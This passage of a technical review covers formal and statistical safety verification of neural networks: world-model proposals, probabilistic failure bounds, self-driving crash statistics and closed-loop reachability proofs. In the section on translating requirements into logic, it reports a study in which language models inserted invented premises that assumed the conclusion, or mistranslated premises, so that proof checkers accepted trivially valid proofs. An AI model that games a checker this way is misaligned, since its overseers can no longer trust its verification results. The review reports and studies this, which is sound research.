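- A verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on both Reluplex and the braking study. The guarantee may be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

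Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. They write that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a harmful behaviour that testers cannot practically trigger. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence of future safety only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. The comparison supports better theory in general more than it supports their proposal, since bridge builders did not need a model of human society.

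The proposal requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to safety. The TIGARS notes on open systems, written four years earlier, argue that this is impossible for an autonomous system in public use, because nobody can set out in advance how it will interact with people, other machines and society. They conclude that failures are inevitable and recommend planning for them by agreeing who is accountable, how to respond and how to improve the system afterwards.

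Dalrymple and colleagues allow for some of this uncertainty by letting a developer use several world models, assign probabilities to them, and include more possible effects than will occur. This helps with known uncertainties, such as how slippery a road is, but much less with effects nobody has thought of, because they may be missing from every model. Testing has the same weakness, since it also assumes that the future resembles the conditions tested. A written world model at least lets others inspect that assumption.

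Another objection is that nobody can define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise, but they point to theoretical definitions and to specific settings where engineers can define harm. They also suggest using several specifications at once, in case one is wrong. Harm is easy to define for a braking car, but a usable definition for a general assistant that answers medical, legal and personal questions remains a research goal.

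The braking study is a very small example of the proposal. The equations of motion and the image generator form the world model, the specification is to stop before the obstacle, and the verifier decided every cell for the grey images. This took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about 43 days on one GPU, for a world with two changing quantities and one obstacle. Nobody has proved that even this simple world model matches a real road.

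### Translating requirements into logic

Language models could write specifications much faster than people can, but a proof is useful only if the formula matches the requirement. For example, a model might reverse the requirement "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car stops" to "if the car stops, a pedestrian is on the crossing", which a car that never stops would satisfy. Or it might write "a pedestrian is on the crossing and the car stops" and use this as an assumption. Any proof that the car stops would then be valid but trivial, because the assumption already includes that conclusion.

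Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested how often this happens. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both since overtaken by newer models, 303 logic problems in English, each with several premises and a conclusion. The models had to translate each problem for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or disprove the conclusion. Lean can check whether a proof follows from the translated premises, but not whether the translation is right.

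When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of its outputs. The models answered about 86% of the problems in the larger set correctly. Kim and colleagues then told the models which answer to prove, even when it was wrong, and the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A language model reviewed 124 wrong answers and rated the translation faithful in 95.

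Results were worse when translation and proof were separate steps and the second had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added invented premises in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 that the researchers analysed, 59 assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two steps reveals the added premises immediately, so a developer could block them automatically.

DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes in the translation and almost never changed the premises in the second step. In one problem, a premise stated where someone had won, but the model translated it as stating which event they had won, which was the conclusion it had to prove. The premise stayed the same between the steps, so comparing them would not reveal the error. In another problem, the model translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error. The true rate of unfaithful translation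 may therefore be higher than the study could measure.

These were short exercises with known answers, whereas engineering requirements are often ambiguous and have no answer key. A team that uses a language model to write specifications should therefore have people check the formulas and their assumptions, and test them on cases where the right result is obvious.

### An argument that some safe behaviour cannot be certified

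Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that AI safety verification has a limit that no increase in computing power could remove. The paper represents each interaction with an AI system as a binary string x that encodes the input, the output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million.

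Hasan proves that, for any fixed and sound system of proof, there is a number beyond which the system can never prove a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print its x.
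3. That program needs only a fixed amount of text plus the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. For large n, its length is far less than n.
4. So a program shorter than n prints x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

The theorem is sound and closely follows a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. But it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity. The theorem rules out proving that an interaction is both compliant and that complex, whereas a safety verifier needs to prove only that it is compliant.

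Suppose a policy treats each interaction as a binary string that complies if its last digit is 0. Half of all strings of any given length comply, so Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful holds. Some of these strings are about as complex as a string of that length can be, but a verifier can still certify every one by reading the last digit. Similarly, a tool can check that a car's planned speed is below the limit however complicated the camera image is.

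Hasan recommends instead attaching to each output a proof that it complies, which a checker then confirms. If the conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no such proof in the checker's system, so attaching proofs would not avoid the limit.

The limits explained in the first section apply to ordinary programs in general, but they do not prevent proofs about particular programs or about networks of fixed size.

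## Bounding how often a failure occurs

Reliability, one of the seven attributes in the TIGARS notes, concerns how often something fails. An engineer might require that a component fail less than once in a million uses, which allows some failures. A verifier that returns only yes or no cannot check this requirement, because its result is the same whether the network fails on half of its inputs or on one in a billion.

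Most of the ACAS Xu networks, for example, violate property 2. Boetius and colleagues give the exact share of the property's input region where three of them fail: 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20%. All three get the verdict "violated", although one fails about fifteen times as often as another.

An all-or-nothing proof can also be impossible because of how engineers model sensor noise, regardless of the network. They often use a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which allows errors of any size but makes large ones extremely rare. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* that verifiers requiring a bounded range of inputs can hardly handle such noise.

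A failure probability depends on how likely each input is, so every guarantee about it needs an assumption about where the inputs come from. Researchers offer three main guarantees:

| Guarantee | What it states | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | The failure probability lies between two computed numbers | The stated input distribution is right, and the verifier is sound |
| Statistical bound | The failure probability is below a computed number, by a method that is wrong at most, say, 5% of the time | The samples are independent and come from the conditions of use, and the system does not change |
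| Conformal prediction | The next output stays within a computed limit with at least a chosen probability, averaged over possible sets of samples | The next input comes from the same source as the samples, and their order carries no information |

### A proved bound, worked in full

Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) again, with x equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. How often is the output at least 0.5?

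Branch and bound can answer this if the verifier adds up probabilities instead of stopping at a counterexample. The lower bound is the total probability of the cases where the output is always at least 0.5. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the cases where it is always below 0.5. Before any splitting, the bounds are 0 and 1.

| Split | Inputs | Probability | Output | At least 0.5? | Bounds after the split |
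|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Undecided | |
| | 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Always | 0.5 and 1 |
| At 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | Only at x = 0.5 | |
| | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | Always | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The point x = 0.5 has probability zero, so the answer is exactly 0.75. The second row relies on linear bounds because interval arithmetic would leave that case undecided.

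The answer is exact partly by luck, because the second split falls where the output crosses 0.5. If the threshold were 0.3, splits at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 would give bounds of 0.75 and 0.875, and each further halving of the undecided piece would halve the gap. The bounds would approach the true value, 0.85, without reaching it. Boetius and colleagues prove that their method converges in this way unless the network's output equals the threshold with positive probability. The question "how often is f(x) at least 1?" is an exception, since f(x) is exactly 1 on half of the inputs.

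The answer also depends on the distribution of x. If x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the same network reaches 0.5 only half the time.

### What probabilistic verifiers can do

Boetius and colleagues built their tool on the bound propagation used in ordinary verifiers. The tool works first on the undecided boxes with the highest probability, and its bounds are valid whenever a user stops it. They tested it on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The table shows how often three ACAS Xu networks violate property 2 when all inputs in its region are equally likely. The exact rates come from an earlier tool, and the last column comes from a sampling method with 99.9% confidence.

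| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Statistical upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 3.61% (65 seconds) |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.73% (20 seconds) |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 4.52% (57 seconds) |

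On two of the three networks, ten seconds of proof gave a smaller upper bound than about a minute of this sampling method. None of these numbers is a failure rate in flight, because encounters in flight are not spread evenly.

Probabilities also allow a verifier to check demographic parity, a more demanding test of fairness than dependency fairness. Demographic parity compares the approval rates of two groups, and a common rule requires the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. Suppose a verifier proves that a bank's network approves between 40% and 45% of women and between 48% and 50% of men. The ratio is then at least 40/50, or 80%, so the rule holds.

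Boetius and colleagues checked this rule on networks that predict income from American census data. With ten neurons and up to seven inputs, the proof took less than 30 minutes. With eight inputs, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations, it exceeded the one-hour limit. For four inputs, enlarging the network to up to 10,000 neurons hardly changed the time. However, the larger networks were no better at the task and may have learned equally simple decision boundaries. The input distribution was a model fitted to the census data, so the proofs apply to that model of the population.

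Li and colleagues split the inputs more selectively. Their tool samples the network to estimate where safe outputs turn into unsafe ones, then splits along that boundary. An ordinary verifier checks each resulting box, so the bounds are proved even though sampling guides the splitting. They tested the tool on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs and on a network that lands a simulated rocket.

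| Networks | Inputs | ReLUs | Gap between the bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points | 47 to 386 seconds |
| Rocket lander | 9 | 100 | 7.9 to 65.2 percentage points | 13 to 34 seconds |

On ACAS Xu, an earlier tool called ProbStar left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points, and plain halving of the inputs timed out after two hours on all nine networks. The best new result still allows a failure probability of up to 1.5%, 15,000 times too high to support a claim of one failure in a million.

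The main obstacle to bounding a failure rate is the number of inputs. Leading verifiers of yes-or-no properties avoid this obstacle by splitting ReLUs instead of inputs, but the resulting regions are not boxes, and Boetius and colleagues explain that their probabilities take a lot of computation. They also note that computing the failure rate exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. A camera image has thousands of inputs, and nobody has a formula for the probability of each image.

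### The 3/n rule

Sampling avoids the problem of many inputs. It requires only that someone can run the system and recognise a failure. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. The 95% bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

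For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate is above 0.3%, a run of 1,000 successes has less than a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that this particular system's rate is below 0.3% also depends on what was known about the system beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

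To support a claim of one failure in a million, a team needs three million failure-free trials. That is practical for a small network if a computer can generate the inputs and check the outputs. Such a bound would be far tighter than any of the proved bounds above, but it would have a small chance of being wrong. A proof removes that chance, but the assumed input distribution may still be wrong, which is often the larger doubt. Proved bounds are therefore most valuable when the distribution is well known, as it may be for the noise of a calibrated sensor.

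### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses samples, but its guarantee is about the next input. A tester chooses a score for how bad an output is, runs the network on 99 inputs and records the worst score. A 100th input from the same source has at most a 1% chance of scoring worse, because each of the 100 is equally likely to be the worst. More generally, if the limit is set at the k-th smallest of m scores, the next score is within it with probability at least k/(m + 1). If every output that scores within the limit meets the requirement, the next output meets it with at least that probability.

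The guarantee needs no formula for the input distribution, but it needs exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 inputs is equally likely. It does not apply if the first 99 images come from summer and the next from winter.

The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 99 samples that could have been drawn. An unlucky set can miss the bad cases and give a limit that later inputs exceed more than 1% of the time. The 3/n rule again gives a bound, here about 3%, that holds with 95% confidence for the set actually drawn.

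*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool with a conformal mode for networks too large for exact analysis, such as those that label every pixel of a lung X-ray. The time this mode takes depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its architecture. Two tools in the 2026 verification competition offered this method, and the report by Ladner and colleagues describes one of them as providing only probabilistic guarantees. A conformal result cannot replace a proof for every input, since the samples may miss a rare counterexample.

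### How many miles are enough?

The best-known use of statistical bounds is for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

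Other questions require more driving. The table gives the miles needed for each, using the human rates for 2013.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
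| Its rate is lower, if it is truly 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger because the relative uncertainty of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count, so an estimate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. The last row is calculated for a 5% chance of wrongly finding an improvement and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

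*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without reasons to expect it to be safe, and miles driven without a death add to that confidence. Suppose a car's true rate is either 1 or 10 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of driving 30 million miles without a death is 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one. After such a run, engineers who were 90% confident in the lower rate should be 99% confident, while those who were 10% confident should be 62% confident. The message acknowledges that the conclusion still depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence.

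### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
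| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these differences. The rounded figures in the first row correspond to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8.

The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the count. For the second row, Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with current traffic rather than with a careful driver.

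Waymo publishes the data behind its analysis, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has also studied its record. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports the institute's study, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, though the two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash.

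Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that is the minimum for a fleet with no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

The results apply to the roads and weather in which the cars drove, which included no freeways and almost no snow. They also measure the whole service rather than the software alone, because a car can request advice from a remote human.

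They also do not describe one version of that software. Waymo combines all its releases because separating them would leave too few miles for each. If each new release started from zero, it would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Waymo now drives millions of miles a week, so it could reach 14 million after release, but each update would restart the count. The same test for deaths would require 275 million miles. Carrying evidence over from an earlier release requires an argument that the change did not introduce a new fault.

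Crash rates are least informative about attacks, because attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them from ordinary traffic. If a particular pattern on a stop sign made a car ignore the sign, but nobody had yet put that pattern on a road, 271 million miles of driving would not reveal the fault. Anyone who discovered the pattern could then use it repeatedly. A proved bound on the probability of failure has the same weakness, because a region with a probability of one in a billion may contain every input an attacker needs.

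## Proving that a controlled system stays safe over time

A vehicle's controller produces a long series of outputs, and each one changes the next input. The vehicle can therefore crash even if every output meets its requirement. For example, Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks rules out the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. If a network alternated every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn, every output would satisfy the property, but the turns would cancel out and the drone would fly almost straight at the other aircraft.

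To exclude such cases, a proof has to cover the closed-loop system, so it needs both the network and a model of how the vehicle moves. The system's state is a list of numbers describing it at one moment, such as the gap between two cars and their speeds. The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from the permitted starting states. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe state, such as a gap of zero.

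### Following a car step by step

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the car in front. In a simple version, the car in front drives at a constant 30 m/s, the desired gap is 40 m, and the controller acts once a second. Let e be the gap minus 40 m, and let w be the closing speed, which is the following car's speed minus 30 m/s. The controller sets the acceleration to e/4 − w, so the car speeds up if the gap is too long and brakes if it is closing too fast. If the gap changes at the old speed during each second, the next values are

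e⁺ = e − w

w⁺ = w + (e/4 − w) = e/4

Suppose the gap starts between 44 and 48 m and the following car's initial speed is between 30 and 32 m/s. Reachability analysis computes the set of possible states after one second, then uses that set as the starting point for the next second, and so on. The table compares the true range of gaps with the range from interval arithmetic.

| Time | Gaps that can occur | Gaps from interval arithmetic |
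|---|---|---|
| Start | 44 to 48 m | 44 to 48 m |
| 1 second | 42 to 48 m | 42 to 48 m |
| 2 seconds | 41 to 46 m | 40 to 47 m |
| 5 seconds | 40.1 to 41.5 m | 34.6 to 47.0 m |
| 10 seconds | 40.0 to 40.1 m | 24.2 to 55.9 m |
| 15 seconds | 40.0 m | −0.6 to 80.6 m |

The error arises because interval arithmetic keeps the gap and the speed in separate ranges. After one second, a car with a gap of 48 m must be closing at 2 m/s. The separate ranges also allow a gap of 48 m with a closing speed of 1 m/s, which no run produces. Each later step carries this impossible state forward and adds others, and the range eventually grows by about 21% a second. After 15 seconds it includes a collision, although every real run settles at 40 m.

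The error disappears here if the verifier keeps the starting values in its formulas. After two seconds e equals ¾e₀ − w₀, where e₀ and w₀ are the starting values, which gives the exact range of 41 to 46 m. Real verifiers use more elaborate sets that preserve these links to the starting values. But networks and most physical systems are not linear, so the verifier has to over-approximate at every step and the errors still accumulate. Splitting the set of starting states into smaller sets reduces them.

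Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a more realistic cruise control problem. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds. The car in front starts 79 to 100 m ahead at about 32 m/s and then brakes at about 2 m/s². The following car starts at about 30 m/s. The gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 m at the start. Four tools proved that it does, each taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

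The proof covers only five seconds, and the car in front is still travelling at about 23 m/s when they end. This kind of analysis guarantees safety only up to the last step it computes, unless a later reachable set fits inside an earlier one.

### Guarantees with no time limit

An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe for ever. To prove that a set is invariant, a verifier only has to check one step, but from every state in the set.

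A certificate is a function that makes such a proof possible. In the table, F(x) is the state that follows x, and x* is the target state.

| Object | Conditions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant I | If x is in I, then F(x) is in I | The system never leaves I |
| Barrier certificate B | B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state; B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state; if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0 | The system never reaches an unsafe state |
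| Lyapunov function V | V(x*) = 0; for every other x, V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x) | The system settles at the target, if V is continuous and the states stay in a bounded region |

For motion in continuous time, the last condition on V becomes a negative rate of change, dV/dt < 0.

A Lyapunov function for the simple cruise control is

V = |e| + 2|e − 2w|

The equations of motion show that e − 2w halves every second, and that the next e is the average of e and e − 2w. It follows that

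V(F(x)) ≤ ½|e| + 1½|e − 2w| ≤ ¾V(x)

So V falls by at least a quarter every second, and the gap settles at 40 m. V also gives a barrier certificate. It is at most 24 at the start, and a collision would require e ≤ −40 and therefore V ≥ 40, so B = V − 24 meets all three conditions. This proves that the cars never collide, whereas interval arithmetic could not rule out a collision after 15 seconds.

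### Training a neural certificate

For most systems nobody knows a suitable formula, so researchers train a network to serve as the certificate. The function V above is already a very small ReLU network, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Training a larger one usually goes as follows:

1. Sample many states and train the network to satisfy the certificate's conditions at each of them.
2. Search for states that violate the conditions, using the same kind of attack that finds adversarial images, and train on those states too.
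3. Combine the certificate, the controller and the model of the physics into one network, and run a verifier over the whole region of states.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and repeat. If it proves the conditions, the certificate is valid.

Suppose the certificate has the form |e| + c|e − 2w| and training has so far set c to ½. The function then falls at every state in the starting range, so sampling from that range finds no problem. But it rises from 1 to 1.5 when the gap is exactly 40 m and the following car is 1 m/s slower than the car in front. Training on this counterexample would increase c, and the calculation above proves that c = 2 works for every state.

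The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP tests the third step. Its tasks have two to six state variables, and the verifier must check the conditions throughout a bounded state space instead of around sample points. Ladner and colleagues describe two certificates for each task, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning. The competing tools proved six certificates and refuted six, as one would expect if fine-tuning had repaired every faulty one. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, found all six violations but proved none of the valid certificates, so on these tasks proving certificates was harder than refuting them.

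Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. Each of its 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two values. The rings leave out the area around the target, where V and its decrease both approach zero and leave a verifier almost no margin. Because they are chosen at random, the rings may also miss other parts of the region, so solving all 80 instances would not necessarily prove that the drone is stable.

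Verifying Lyapunov functions has become faster. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the developers of α,β-CROWN report a method that discards parts of a case that are already known to be safe. It cut the total running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half.

In 2026, VNN-COMP added a nonlinear adaptive cruise control benchmark with one network and 50 instances. It is available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows the nonlinear arithmetic that stopping distances require. Its proposers had supplied no description when Ladner and colleagues wrote their report. α,β-CROWN achieved or shared the top score on all six benchmarks in the competition's extended track, including this one, but scores are relative to the other tools, so they do not show how many instances it solved.

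### What closed-loop tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that analyse physical systems, has a category for neural controllers. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The table gives the best result from any tool.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved |
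| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Proved for all three controllers |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advice | 10 s | Three cases proved, five violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | One controller proved, one violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved |
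| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | Proved for both controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved only from a smaller starting set |

The number of state variables does not determine how hard a system is to verify. CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds, although CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The cart and pole have four variables, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps in ten seconds. CORA's proof for the cart and pole starts from ranges 40% as wide in every dimension, less than 3% of the original set by volume.

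In the docking problem, the spacecraft's speed limit falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The spacecraft can also start close to the limit, since the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach could prove the property when the range of starting velocities was halved.

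For collision avoidance, the tools assumed that the pilot always responds to advice with a middle acceleration, or always with the worst one. A proof under either assumption does not cover a pilot who mixes the two.

*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded better results than the year before, but the 2026 verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025. JuliaReach became much faster on several problems. Most problems still require a proof of safety over only a few seconds, which is long enough for a single manoeuvre but not for a journey.

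### Collision avoidance over a whole encounter

Proofs of the ten ACAS Xu properties do not show whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. Bak and Tran (2022) examined this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, under assumptions that favour the system. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone turns immediately as advised, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. An encounter counts as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally when they have no vertical separation left.

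Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the collision states into 1,267,200 small groups.
2. For each group, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the latter case, there is a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

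To make the third step manageable, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This makes the number of possible inputs finite, so a computer can run the networks on each one, however large the networks are.

The method usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collision still happened when Bak and Tran replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, a slow drone starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back. A third case takes 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, which represent the same direction.

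Random testing finds such failures much less reliably. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When they started at different heights and were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. In 150 million simulations at the same height, no drone that collided was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

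These counterexamples do not show that the networks increase the overall risk of collision, because a system can cause a few near collisions while preventing many. Designers judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them, which can obscure individual failures such as the case in which the networks turn the drone back into danger.

Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. An aircraft could use the same rounding in flight, and the proof would then apply to its onboard system. However, the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss a collision between checks. Bak and Tran note that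 standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use it to prove that any controller obeying a certain rule keeps the system safe for ever. The rule limits which actions the controller may take in each state. A network verifier then checks that the neural controller obeys the rule at every state in the invariant, a set of states the system cannot leave while the controller obeys the rule.

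Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a very simple example. A car at position p must keep p above zero, and its controller chooses a velocity v at least every T seconds. The rule is p + Tv > 0, which permits any velocity that cannot take the car to zero before the next decision. The network's specification is therefore

if p > 0, then p + Tv > 0

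This requirement constrains a single output, but meeting it keeps the car safe indefinitely. Unlike property 3, it comes from a proof about the whole system.

Realistic rules contain terms such as v², which most network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves these terms produce between straight lines so that an ordinary verifier can search for violations, and then check each region it finds against the exact formula. They used this method to analyse eight networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice. For intruders in level flight, two of the networks were safe and six were unsafe. They found 49,428 regions of counterexamples for one unsafe network. In one encounter, a network's advice changes from climb to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

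The two proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advice. They also do not hold when the intruder is climbing or descending, since a partial search of those cases found counterexamples for both of these networks too.

Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to adaptive cruise control, where it took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove safety or list every violation. Prebet and colleagues then extended the work to a highway in which the car in front may accelerate or brake at any time. Suppose the following car can always brake at b or harder, and the car in front can never brake harder than B. The free distance between them must exceed

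v²/2b − u²/2B

where v is the speed of the following car and u that of the car in front. If both drive at 30 m/s, b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the free distance must be more than 75 − 56.25 = 18.75 m. The following car may do something other than brake only if it could still stop in time after its next decision. Prebet and colleagues proved that this rule prevents collisions on a journey of any length. But both networks they trained for the task broke it, and the unsafe behaviour of one led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment.

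### The model may be wrong

All these proofs are about a model, and the main objection to them is that the real vehicle may behave differently. In the highway study, for example, the written specification defined "brake" as an action that always slows a moving car, but in the supplied simulator it lowered a target speed in steps of 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that simulator, let alone to a real car. Prebet and colleagues changed the simulator's settings and trained new networks before continuing.

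Smaller differences can also reverse a result. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved the property. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously and found a violation. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had already traced a disagreement on this benchmark to that assumption. LSNC-ReLU replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof there covers an approximation of equations that already approximate a real drone.

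Most of these proofs also assume that the controller receives the exact distance and speed, but a real car has to estimate them from sensor data, often camera images, which are much harder to model.

Engineers can prove safety for a range of models instead of one. The highway proof lets reaction time and braking force vary within limits, and it lets the other driver choose any acceleration their car is capable of. Engineers can measure braking force on wet and dry roads and set the limits accordingly. Wider limits make the proof more credible but require longer gaps between cars, and a controller that is safe within narrow limits may fail within wider ones.

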